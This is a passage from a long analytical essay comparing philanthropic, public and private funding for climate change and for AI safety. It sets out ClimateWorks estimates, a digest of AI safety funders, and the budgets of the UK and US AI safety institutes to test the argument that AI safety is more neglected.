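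Investors' choices lend this view some support. Of the roughly $1.25 trillion that private sources provided in 2024, only about $4 billion went to adaptation, although CPI's data on private adaptation are patchy. The Policy Center for the New South's *The New Architects of Climate Action* (2026) argues that private climate finance "does not always directly serve climate objectives", because investors look for returns and avoid risk. The report mainly criticizes private investors' lack of accountability for where the money goes, but its argument also applies here, because total spending can be large while important work goes unfunded.

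The opposing view is that motives don't matter. A tonne of carbon dioxide that stays out of the atmosphere does the same good whether the investor was an environmentalist or a pension fund. If companies will build solar farms for profit, donors don't have to, and a problem that markets are helping to solve needs less extra money than one they ignore. (Why clean technology became cheap enough for this to happen is a separate question.)

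This is right about solar farms, where a donor's money would mostly replace a bank's. But donors can still do good by funding other work, such as a campaign for a better electricity market or research into cleaner cement. That work doesn't become less valuable because a bank has financed a solar farm. The campaign could become more valuable, if bad rules are holding up cheap solar power.

#### What the argument requires

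The neglectedness argument is about the value of the next dollar, so the relevant figure is the amount already going to the things that dollar could buy. This includes all the commercial money for someone deciding whether to invest in a solar developer, but a philanthropist choosing between grants would mainly count other grants and public spending on similar work. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes the related proposal of asking how much money goes to a particular solution rather than to the problem.

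80,000 Hours asks how many resources are going towards solving the problem, which could be read as the full $2 trillion. Its formula works with that total if it is used consistently. Tractability depends on what doubling the resources would achieve, which means adding $2 trillion a year under the full total, or $185 billion under the narrow measure. The two versions give the same value for the next dollar if the extra $2 trillion would solve about 11 times as much of the problem as the extra $185 billion.

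It is a mistake to use the $2 trillion to measure neglectedness and then assume that climate change and AI safety are equally tractable. This assumption implies that another $2 trillion a year for climate change would solve no larger a share of that problem than another half a billion dollars would solve of AI risk. That could be true, but it is a much stronger claim than people making it probably realize.

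Counting profitable clean-energy investment as climate spending can also count its effect twice. The investment lowers future emissions, and if a forecast of warming allows for this, the estimate of the problem's importance is already lower. Adding the same investment to the resources that make climate change less neglected, without raising tractability to match, lowers the problem's priority a second time. 80,000 Hours gave both the growth of climate finance and the lower chance of extreme warming as reasons for moving climate change down its list. These reasons are not fully independent, since the investment presumably helped to lower the forecasts.

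Something like the narrow measure is therefore better than the full total for comparing grants with grants, even though it leaves out a lot of public support. CPI's full total for 2024 was about 4,000 times AI safety philanthropy in 2025, while the narrow measure was about 370 times. If returns are logarithmic and everything else is equal, using the narrow measure reduces the estimated advantage of AI safety by a factor of 11 but does not eliminate it.

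The same test should apply to AI. Suppose a company spends $10 million training its model to follow instructions reliably. Customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask, so the company would probably have done most of this work even if nobody there worried about catastrophe. All $10 million counts as AI safety spending at full cost, but under the additionality test perhaps only a small part does, such as checks for dangerous behaviour that customers would never see. The half a billion dollars that philanthropists gave in 2025 excludes companies' own safety budgets, so comparing it with the full $2 trillion counts profitable work for climate change but not for AI.

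## How much do philanthropists give to climate and to AI safety?

Grants from foundations and private donors are the part of climate finance most like AI safety philanthropy. Todd put these grants at $6–10 billion a year as of 2024. Such figures usually come from ClimateWorks, an American nonprofit that tracks giving to climate mitigation and is itself funded by foundations. Its latest range is higher than Todd's.

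### How ClimateWorks reaches its total

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals worldwide gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024. Foundations gave about $6 billion of this, according to *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026). That leaves between $5.7 billion and $12.4 billion from individuals, whose giving accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty.

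The foundation figure is firmer because it comes from records of grants. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) describes how ClimateWorks compiled the previous edition. ClimateWorks collected data from over 90 leading climate foundations, added what it could find on websites, in tax filings and in shared databases, and took steps to avoid counting a grant twice. It counts payments rather than pledges, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years adds $5 million to each year's total. If it doesn't know how long a grant lasts, it assumes one year, so some of the money is counted too early.

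Nobody has equivalent records for individuals, who give to thousands of charities and mostly don't publish anything. ClimateWorks relies instead on market-sizing research by Barton Consulting and Wealth-X, a company that collects data on rich people. They estimated that individuals gave about $10.5 billion to climate mitigation in 2023, excluding very large gifts, and that those gifts added between $215 million and $1.9 billion.

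ClimateWorks then made its own checks and estimated that individuals gave $5–11 billion in 2023, including large gifts. Adding even the lowest estimate for large gifts to the consultants' $10.5 billion brings it to $10.7 billion, near the top of that range. ClimateWorks therefore seems to think the consultants' figure is much more likely to be too high than too low.

Large gifts were already a problem in earlier editions. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate giving flatlined in 2022 but foundations giving rose slightly* reports that the estimate for gifts of $50,000 or more went from $500 million–$2 billion in 2021 to $200 million–$1.5 billion in 2022. Helen Mountford, who runs ClimateWorks, could not say for certain what the change meant because outsiders had compiled the figures.

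The table shows how the estimates have grown. The 2022 total comes from *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023).

| Year | Foundations, billions of dollars | Foundations and individuals, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 | – |
| 2020 | 2.3 | – |
| 2021 | 3.4 | – |
| 2022 | 4.2 | 7.8–12.8 |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 9.3–15.8 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 11.7–18.4 |

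ClimateWorks revises its figures for past years in each edition, so the growth rates are approximate. Menon and Dooley say foundation giving rose by 30% in 2024, which implies about $4.6 billion for 2023 rather than $4.8 billion.

ClimateWorks also says that climate mitigation received about 2.1% of the world's philanthropic giving in 2024, passing 2% for the first time. Esmaeili and colleagues put all giving worldwide at $885 billion in 2023. If the total was about the same in 2024, climate's share was 2.1% at the top of the range of climate estimates, 1.7% at the middle and 1.3% at the bottom. Unless world giving fell a lot in 2024, climate passed 2% only if the true amount was near the top of that range.

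These figures leave out adaptation, which ClimateWorks tracks separately. *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m* (Holder) reports that annual adaptation giving reached a record $870 million. Including it would raise the $6 billion from foundations by roughly 15%.

Full figures for climate giving in 2025 don't exist yet, so any comparison with AI safety giving after 2024 has to use an old climate figure or a guess. Menon and Dooley say that early survey responses and interviews suggest climate giving "held firm or continued to increase" in 2025.

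### From $9 million to over $1 billion

Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that work on extreme risks from AI began with a small group of private donors. The investor Peter Thiel was the lead donor to one early organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field was spending about $9 million a year by 2017, a figure that included some research inside companies.

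Coefficient Giving has since become by far the largest funder, mostly with money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

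The best starting point for the rest of the field is a digest of AI safety funders that circulated on effective altruist forums in July 2026. Its compiler gathered public information about each funder and made best guesses where there was none. The digest gives no total, but its rows can be added up. It has only one annual figure each for two small funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table below uses that figure for both years.

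| Funder | 2025, millions of dollars | 2026, expected, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
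| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,793** |

Philanthropists gave roughly $0.55 billion to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient's share would fall from 72% to 56%, mainly because of Longview, which advises rich donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Most of the increase would come from funders already in the field, and the OpenAI Foundation is the only large newcomer.

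#### Why are there two figures for Coefficient in 2025?

The digest's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is $400 million, and Coefficient's own figure is $351 million. The two figures cover different grants. The digest's compiler added up the grants on two of Coefficient's public lists, one for AI and one for reducing global catastrophic risks in general, which can include work that is only partly about AI. The AI list presumably also includes governance and policy grants, which Coefficient doesn't mention in describing what its $351 million covers.

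But the public lists leave out grants that Coefficient hasn't published, so the true figure on the digest's broader definition could be above $400 million. If we use $351 million instead, the total for the field in 2025 is $505 million, so "roughly half a billion" is right either way.

### How far can one trust the AI totals?

The 2025 total is fairly reliable, since most of it is money that funders have already committed. The 2026 total is a forecast, and some of its rows are much less reliable than others.

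#### Double counting

Some of the money appears in two rows. Coefficient gives money to BlueDot Impact, which now makes small grants of its own, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons gets its first money from Moskovitz, from the Long-Term Future Fund and from Jaan Tallinn, who also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Double counting among the small funds has very little effect on the total. The five most likely to be passing on other funders' money are Lightcone Commons, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund. Even if every dollar from them is a duplicate, the overcount is $43 million, or 2.4% of the 2026 total. An overlap between Longview and another large funder would matter more, since Longview mostly advises donors on grants, and those donors may also give in other ways.

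#### Half a year, doubled

The $350 million figure for Longview is an extrapolation. Its website listed a running total for AI of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The compiler doubled the $177 million difference to estimate a full year.

Large donors don't give evenly through the year, so the second half could easily be much bigger or smaller than the first. The starting figure of $89 million also looks a little odd. Longview reportedly directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. If all the money from both years was for AI, very little of the $89 million is left for 2018 to 2023. Longview may have given very little in those years, or the website may have been out of date at the end of 2025, in which case some of the $177 million belongs to that year.

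#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain figure in the table. The compiler started with the roughly $130 million that the Foundation had announced by July and took into account its plan to give about $1 billion to all causes.

But only part of the $130 million is for AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads this programme, describes it as money for "AI resilience", which covers four areas: defending against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. He gives no breakdown, but an even split would put about $33 million into model safety. Biosecurity and cybersecurity grants might also count as AI safety if they defend against attacks that AI makes easier. Research on how chatbots affect teenagers' friendships would not normally count as preventing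 severe harm from advanced AI.

More recent reports give much larger totals but don't show where the money went. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on the Foundation's tax filing by the Chinese technology site IT之家. In 2025 it gave only about $41 million, to over 200 organisations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

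The $1 billion is for all causes, and several announced grants are clearly unrelated to AI safety. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) adds $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, such as arts organisations and newsrooms, to explore uses of AI. These three total at least $275 million, which leaves up to $725 million for everything else, including a separate programme on jobs.

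Those numbers give a rough range for the whole field in 2026. At the low end, if Longview moves no more money after June and the OpenAI Foundation gives AI safety only the $33 million above, the total is $1.4 billion. At the high end, if the whole $725 million counts as AI safety, which is almost certainly too generous, the total is about $2.3 billion. A figure somewhat above $1.5 billion seems reasonable, and the true figure is unlikely to be much lower.

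#### Commitments and payments

That range still mostly reflects commitments, though, while ClimateWorks counts payments. The difference is large for a funder that has just started making big multi-year grants.

Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Counted as commitments, these two grants add more than $138 million to one year's total. By ClimateWorks's method, they would add about $58 million a year at first ($35 million for Redwood and $23 million for Epoch).

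Suppose Coefficient paid out every grant over two years, half in the year of the commitment and half in the next.

| | 2025, millions of dollars | 2026, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 351 | 1,000 |
| Half of this year's commitments | 176 | 500 |
| Half of last year's commitments | 84 | 176 |
| Payments | 260 | 676 |

Payments would be 26% below commitments in 2025 and 32% below in 2026. These percentages are only illustrative because real grants vary in length, but when a funder is growing quickly, its commitments exceed its payments. On this assumption, $1.5 billion of commitments across the field in 2026 would mean about $1.2 billion of payments, and less if other funders also make multi-year grants.

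#### Grants that nobody counted

Past tallies of AI safety funding have tended to miss money. An update to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that the whole field received $111.2 million in 2024, including $10 million from a programme of the US government's National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant programme. Coefficient now says that it alone committed $168 million that year. The tally therefore missed at least a third of Coefficient's funding, either because the grants weren't public yet or because the tally classed them as something else.

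The July 2026 digest could also leave out some donations, because it covers only the funders its compiler knew about. If a rich person quietly gave $20 million to a research group, the digest wouldn't include it.

#### What counts as AI safety?

Campos and Schiff distinguish work on extreme AI risks from AI ethics, which is more concerned with discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power, and from "AI for good", which uses AI to pursue other social goals. The risk and ethics communities overlap, and both are concerned with issues such as manipulation and independent auditing. Including AI ethics would raise the digest's count, and including AI for good could raise it further, because much of the OpenAI Foundation's health spending would qualify.

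A strict count of AI safety funding would be a little lower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity and other risks. Macroscopic Ventures counts research on the welfare of AI systems as AI work, but this is not quite the same as preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

ClimateWorks defines its field more broadly, counting work on air quality, sustainable lifestyles and "the new economy" as well as forests and clean electricity. Comparing its total with one based on a fairly narrow definition of AI safety makes the gap look bigger than it would if both definitions were equally strict.

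### The ratio, year by year

The table below divides climate giving by AI safety giving. Only one row uses the same year for both.

| AI safety figure | AI safety, billions of dollars | Year of climate figure | Climate foundations ÷ AI safety | All climate giving ÷ AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, whole field | 0.009 | 2019 | 190 | – |
| 2024, Coefficient alone | 0.168 | 2024 | 36 | 70–110 |
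| 2025, Coefficient alone | 0.351 | 2024 | 17 | 33–52 |
| 2025, all funders in the digest | 0.554 | 2024 | 11 | 21–33 |
| 2026, Coefficient alone, expected | 1.0 | 2024 | 6 | 12–18 |
| 2026, all funders in the digest, expected | 1.793 | 2024 | 3.3 | 6.5–10 |

The first row compares AI safety spending in 2017 with climate giving in 2019, the first year in ClimateWorks' figures. Its AI figure also includes some company research. The 2024 row uses the same year for both causes but counts only Coefficient's AI safety giving, so its ratios are too high. The 2025 and 2026 rows use climate figures from 2024. Climate giving has probably grown since, which would make those ratios too low.

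The last ratio in the foundation column, 3.3, is too low, but how much too low depends on how fast climate giving has grown since 2024. If climate foundations gave 10% more in each of 2025 and 2026, they would give $7.3 billion in 2026 and the ratio would be 4. If their giving grew by 30% in each of those years, as it did in 2024, they would give $10.1 billion and the ratio would be 5.7. The ratio would also be 4 if we kept the 2024 climate figure but used $1.5 billion for AI safety instead of the digest's total.

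The ratio of climate foundations' giving to Coefficient's AI safety giving alone fell from 36 to 17 to 6 in three years, so the overall fall is not just a result of counting more AI funders over time. Philanthropists gave close to two hundred times as much to climate as to AI safety in the late 2010s, and now give less than ten times as much, on any reasonable assumptions about foundations.

The right ratio must lie between those in the two ratio columns, probably nearer the foundation one. The AI figures include some money from individuals, since Longview and several of the funds pass on private donations. But nobody has estimated the small gifts that people make directly to AI safety charities, in the way that Barton Consulting and Wealth-X did for climate. These gifts are probably a small part of the total, because few members of the public give $50 a month to AI safety, while a great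 many give that much to environmental charities.

If returns are logarithmic and everything else is equal, a grant to AI safety did about 11 times as much good as a grant to climate in 2025, and would do three to six times as much in 2026. That is still a big advantage, and most charities would be delighted to find a way to triple their impact. But it is far below 80,000 Hours' hundredfold threshold, and a modest difference in tractability could cancel it. Someone who prefers AI safety in 2026 on the basis of philanthropic spending needs to rely mainly on the size of the risk. (Whether the field can use this much new money well is also an open question.)

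#### Gaps within climate philanthropy

Climate funding is also spread unevenly across different kinds of work. Esmaeili and colleagues found that foundations gave about $390 million from 2019 to 2023, or $78 million a year, to cut emissions from industry, such as mining, manufacturing and construction. AI safety received more in 2025 alone than industry did in all five years. Planes warm the planet at least as much through contrails and other effects as through their carbon dioxide, but philanthropists spend less than $15 million a year on the problem, according to *Giving Green's 2025 top climate nonprofits regranting fund*, by a charity evaluator that specialises in climate.

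So a donor who cares only about neglectedness should give to contrail research before AI safety as a whole, although some niches within AI safety would also have budgets below $15 million.

### Should philanthropy be compared only with philanthropy?

All these ratios exclude the trillions of dollars that companies, households and governments spend. The argument for excluding this spending is that philanthropists fund work that others won't.

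Mountford makes a version of this argument in a conversation published by the Packard Foundation. She thinks philanthropy is well placed to take risks, learn what works and share it. One of her examples is a philanthropic initiative in India that helped a company called EESL pool orders for fans that use half as much electricity as ordinary ones. Pooling the orders cut costs by up to 30%, and the fans' market share tripled. No single household had a reason to organise the order, although every household that bought a fan benefited.

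Advocacy is an even clearer case. Governments rarely pay people to criticize their policies, and a company is unlikely to fund a truly independent investigation of its own products. Zaremba similarly says that AI companies already invest a lot in model safety, but that the world also needs independent institutions to evaluate their models.

Public spending can make advocacy more valuable. Suppose a $1 million campaign persuades a government to move 1% of its clean energy budget from useless projects to good ones. If the budget is $1 billion, the campaign improves $10 million of spending, but if the budget is $10 billion, it improves $100 million. In this example, donating is ten times better in the country with the larger budget, whereas the usual version of the argument from neglectedness implies that it is worse.

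The reply is that other people's money also uses up good opportunities. A foundation that wants to fund research on low-carbon cement will find that some of the best ideas already have public grants and some of the best chemists already have jobs. All else equal, a problem with little philanthropy and a lot of public money is less pressing than a problem with little of either. And if a government that spends billions on an issue has not funded the project a foundation favours, the project may not be very good.

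The smaller ratio also comes with a lower tractability score, as the narrow measure of climate finance did, because doubling climate philanthropy would add only $6 billion a year, or perhaps $15 billion if giving by individuals is included.

The reasonable position is somewhere in the middle, because other money competes with philanthropy to some extent but not fully. One can express this as a weight:

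competing resources = philanthropic money + weight × other money

A weight of zero means other money doesn't use up any of a philanthropist's opportunities, and a weight of one means a public dollar uses them up as fast as a donated one. For climate, we count as other money the $185 billion of grants and concessional loans that went to it in 2024, but not commercial investment. A little of the $185 billion may be philanthropy. For AI safety, we assume for now that there is no other money, which makes the field look more neglected than it is.

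| Weight on other money | Climate, 2024, billions of dollars | Ratio to AI safety philanthropy, 2025 ($0.554 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 7.9 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 24.5 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 178 |

Nobody has measured the weight. It is probably close to zero for a group that campaigns against government policy, and much higher for a laboratory that could apply for a public grant instead, so a donor has to choose it separately for each project. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 changes the ratio more than moving from the lowest to the highest of ClimateWorks' estimates.

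## How much do governments spend on climate research and on AI safety?

Governments also pay for some AI safety work, mainly through institutes that test advanced AI systems. The closest equivalent for climate change is public research on energy technology and climate science, not including subsidies and infrastructure. By this measure, governments probably spend a few hundred times as much on climate change as on AI safety. But the AI total is so small that a handful of uncounted grants could change the ratio a lot.

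### Energy research

Governments spent $55 billion on energy research, development and demonstration in 2024, according to the IEA's *State of Energy Innovation 2026*. Demonstration means building early full-size versions of a technology, such as a low-emission steel plant, to see whether they work. The IEA estimates that 78% of the money, or about $43 billion, went to low-emissions technologies.

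Spending grew by about 10% a year for seven years and then stalled. The IEA estimates that it fell by 2% in 2025, though it was still about $55 billion, and that the US federal energy research budget fell by 8%.

The $43 billion is a rough figure. The IEA thinks China spends about as much as Europe, which spent $19 billion in 2024, but much of the Chinese figure comes from state-owned companies, and some of it may really be corporate research. The European data are also unsettled. The IEA recently raised its figure for the European Union's own budget in 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion. It had previously left out part of the EU's contribution to nuclear fusion, as well as some awards to factories and promised payments for future hydrogen production. (A payment for each kilogram of hydrogen looks a lot like a subsidy.)

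A narrower count gives a much smaller total. GreentechLead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* reports that the IEA's member countries, which don't include China, budgeted $26.8 billion for energy research in 2024. That includes about $21 billion for low-emissions technologies, if their share was 78%.

Governments don't fund all of this research for the sake of the climate. In 1980, after the oil shocks, IEA members spent 0.1% of their GDP on energy research, about twice today's share, and much of it went to nuclear power. When the IEA surveyed experts about what drove energy innovation in 2025, 80% put energy security among their top three answers, ahead of greenhouse gas emissions. Counting only the spending that wouldn't have happened without concern about the climate would therefore exclude a good part of the $43 billion.

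### Climate science and the American cuts

American agencies spent about $4.2 billion on research into climate and other global environmental change in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025). NASA spent $1.8 billion of this and the National Science Foundation $0.8 billion. The total excludes satellites, and the Department of Defense has not recently reported its share.

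Each agency decides which of its work to include. Adjusted for inflation, the total rose by 59% between 2020 and 2023, and the Department of the Interior's share went from $41 million to $222 million in one year. A jump that large suggests that some agencies had started applying the label to work they were already doing.

Nobody has published a later total. In April 2025 the Trump administration reportedly cancelled the contract for the office that coordinates the research, and work on the next National Climate Assessment reportedly stopped. The administration then proposed very large cuts for fiscal 2026, but Congress rejected most of them. The NASA and NSF figures below come from Emslie (2026). The last row covers the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the agreed amount in that row comes from KTVZ, an Oregon television station.

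| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Requested, 2026 | Agreed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA science | 7,334 | 3,908 | 7,250 |
| NSF research | 7,180 | 3,276 | 7,177 |
| NOAA research office | about 700 | 0 | 634 |

The administration's proposals were poor predictors of the budgets Congress passed. The administration asked to cut NASA science by 47%, and Congress cut it by 1%. Funding for NOAA's research office fell by nearly 10%, but Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Congress moved some of the office's programmes to the National Weather Service, so part of the fall is a transfer. These budgets cover far more than climate, since NASA's includes telescopes and planetary missions.

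For fiscal 2027 the administration again asked Congress to abolish the NOAA office. The House committee's bill would give it 2% less than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). The Senate's draft would keep funding for its programmes flat or raise it slightly, according to Gerard's *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather* (2026). In early December 2026 the agencies were still running on stopgap funding, which expires on 11 December.

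American climate research is worse off than its appropriations suggest, though much better off than the proposed cuts suggested it would be. NOAA had over 12,200 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal 2024 and just over 11,000 in fiscal 2026. The Department of Energy cancelled hundreds of clean-energy grants in 2025, according to *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026).

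The European Union and many national governments also pay for climate science. If together they spend twice as much as the United States, which is only a guess, they add about $8 billion. That would be a large sum for climate science, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of energy research spending.

### AI safety institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has the larger of the two main budgets. It tests leading AI systems before and after release, and researches alignment, control and safeguards against misuse. The British science ministry allocates it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $88 million in the first year and $80 million a year after that.

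DSIT says the later amounts are meant to maintain current operations. But with inflation of 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about a sixth less than £66 million does now. Over the same period, DSIT plans to more than double the budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. It seems odd to plan a real-terms cut to the institute's budget when the systems it tests are improving so quickly, though DSIT can move money between programmes.

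The AI Security Institute also says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. It leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, and the word "mobilise" suggests that some of the money comes from partners. Adding all £15 million to the institute's budget could therefore count the same money twice.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety Institute. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, says that CAISI received $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave its parent agency for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million. IFP's figure is higher because it includes half of a $10 million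 loan from a government technology fund, which is spread over two years.

IFP also estimated what CAISI would need by listing the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it, estimating how many people each would take, and allowing about $350,000 a year per person. It then added computing, contractors and overheads. A limited version that ran basic tests and set baseline standards would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do all the jobs would cost $84 million. The staff numbers are judgement calls, but IFP compared them with those at similar organisations, including the British institute.

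IFP's other benchmark is less convincing. IFP says CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget as the UK does. The British government spends roughly £1.35 trillion a year and the American federal government roughly $7 trillion, so the American equivalent of the UK's £66 million would be about $350 million. That is still more than 20 times CAISI's actual budget.

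CAISI may soon get more money. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's limited version, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

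### The ratio

The table adds up the amounts above. The years differ because the latest American climate science total is for 2023.

| | Year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Low-emissions energy research, worldwide | 2024 | 42,900 |
| US climate and global change research | Fiscal 2023 | 4,200 |
| **Climate total** | | **47,100** |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | 88 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Fiscal 2026 | 15 |
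| **AI safety total** | | **103** |

The climate total is about 460 times the AI safety total. This ratio is probably too high, because the AI total covers only two governments. The European Union has an AI Office, and Canada, Japan and other countries have safety institutes. Including them could plausibly double or triple the AI total, so a fair range for AI safety is $100–300 million. A fair range for climate is $25–55 billion. The low end uses the narrower count of energy research, and the high end adds the guess of $8 billion for other countries' climate science.

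Given these ranges, governments could be spending anywhere from about 80 to 550 times as much on climate research as on AI safety. If the missing governments spend about as much on AI safety as Britain and the United States do together, the ratio is between 230 and 270, depending on whether one includes the extra $8 billion.

Climate science may be a better comparison than energy research, because CAISI mostly measures a risk and tells officials about it, much as climate scientists do. American climate science received about 280 times as much in fiscal 2023 as CAISI did in fiscal 2026, so for the United States the narrower comparison makes little difference.

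#### Public and private money together

Philanthropists gave AI safety about $554 million in 2025, over five times the combined budgets of the British and American institutes. In climate, by contrast, governments spent about eight times as much on research as foundations gave to mitigation in 2024. Donors to AI safety are funding a lot of work that governments would fund in most fields.

If public research counts fully as competing money (a weight of one), climate has about $53 billion (mostly 2024) and AI safety about $0.66 billion (2025), a ratio of 81 to 1. With $1.5 billion of AI safety philanthropy in 2026 and everything else unchanged, the ratio falls to about 33. The 2025 ratio was 11 when only foundations were counted, so adding public research strengthens the case for AI safety considerably but doesn't restore the hundredfold gap.

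Public budgets for AI safety are small, which also suggests that persuading governments to spend more could be a good use of donations. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would add $69 million a year, which is more than any philanthropic funder except Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. A campaign that raised the chance of this by 5 percentage points would be worth about $3.5 million for each year the increase lasted, assuming that CAISI spends money as well as a good charity does. That assumption is debatable, because a government centre can get classified information and the attention of ministers, but it also has to follow the priorities of whoever is in office.

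### What the comparison leaves out

Most of the omissions matter more for AI safety because its total is small. An extra $100 million would double the AI figure but raise the climate figure by only 0.2%.

The hardest spending to classify is general AI research that is partly about safety. CAISI's parent agency had another $45 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, and some of that work, such as finding out how reliable a system is, could reasonably count as safety research. If all of it did, the AI total would be $148 million and the ratio would fall from 460 to about 320. The $5 billion that the US government pledged in July 2026 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*) should not count, because it is for using AI in science rather than making AI safer. Including it would multiply the total by about 50.

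AI safety spending in defence and intelligence is harder to track. IFP expects other departments to help CAISI build tests that need expertise in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it wants CAISI to work with intelligence agencies on foreign AI systems. Other budgets, some of them secret, would cover part of the cost.

Computing power is another hidden contribution. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. If those machines last five years and the institute uses 5% of their capacity, it gets about £15 million of computing a year, equal to nearly a quarter of its budget.

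The table also excludes most of the cost of regulators. The EU's AI Office is partly a regulator, so counting its whole budget as research would overstate spending on AI safety research. If the table included regulators, a fair comparison would also have to count the many people environmental agencies employ to write and enforce emissions rules.

### Can a cheap rule matter more than a large budget?

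A law can make companies spend money that doesn't appear in the government's budget. Suppose a government requires ten AI companies to spend $30 million a year each on outside testing, and pays $10 million for an office to enforce the rule. The budget includes only the $10 million, but the companies spend $300 million a year, about three times what the British and American institutes spend together. If the companies would have done half of the testing anyway, the rule still adds $150 million of testing a year.

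Ethiopia's ban on importing petrol and diesel cars cost little to administer and probably did more for electric cars there than any research programme could have. Carbon prices even raise money for the state. Comparing research budgets leaves out policies like these, and it leaves out more of them for climate change than for AI safety, because governments have been making climate rules for much longer.

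Legislation can also remove protections with almost no public spending. Obernolte is working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a draft law that would make CAISI permanent and set safety provisions for the most advanced models, but would also override many state AI laws. Whether the federal provisions are stronger than the state laws they replace probably matters more than whether CAISI gets $20 million or $27 million.

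The budgets still matter, because a regulator has to understand what it is regulating. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model capable of large-scale cyberattacks, the White House had to set up a task force quickly. IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. Without access, officials have to rely on the company's account of what its model can do.

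Regulators have workable ways to measure the carbon dioxide from a power station, and another year of climate science is unlikely to change whether limiting it makes sense. For AI, some of the tests that a good rule would depend on don't exist yet. IFP describes testing for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) as an open research problem, and thinks CAISI could employ many more people on it before returns diminished much. IFP isn't neutral about CAISI's funding, but it is reasonable to think that a few million dollars of public research may do more for regulation in AI than in climate, because lack of knowledge more often holds back rules on AI.

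## How does clean against fossil investment compare with AI safety against AI development?

In both climate and AI, some spending limits the problem and much other spending enlarges it, so the ratio between the two within each field may be more informative than a total. A clean energy budget of $2 trillion would look enormous if the world invested $200 billion in fossil fuels, but small if it invested $20 trillion. Using ratios also avoids comparing the cost of solar farms directly with that of research salaries. Clean energy gets nearly twice as much investment as fossil fuels, while AI safety probably gets less than a tenth of what AI developers spend on research alone.

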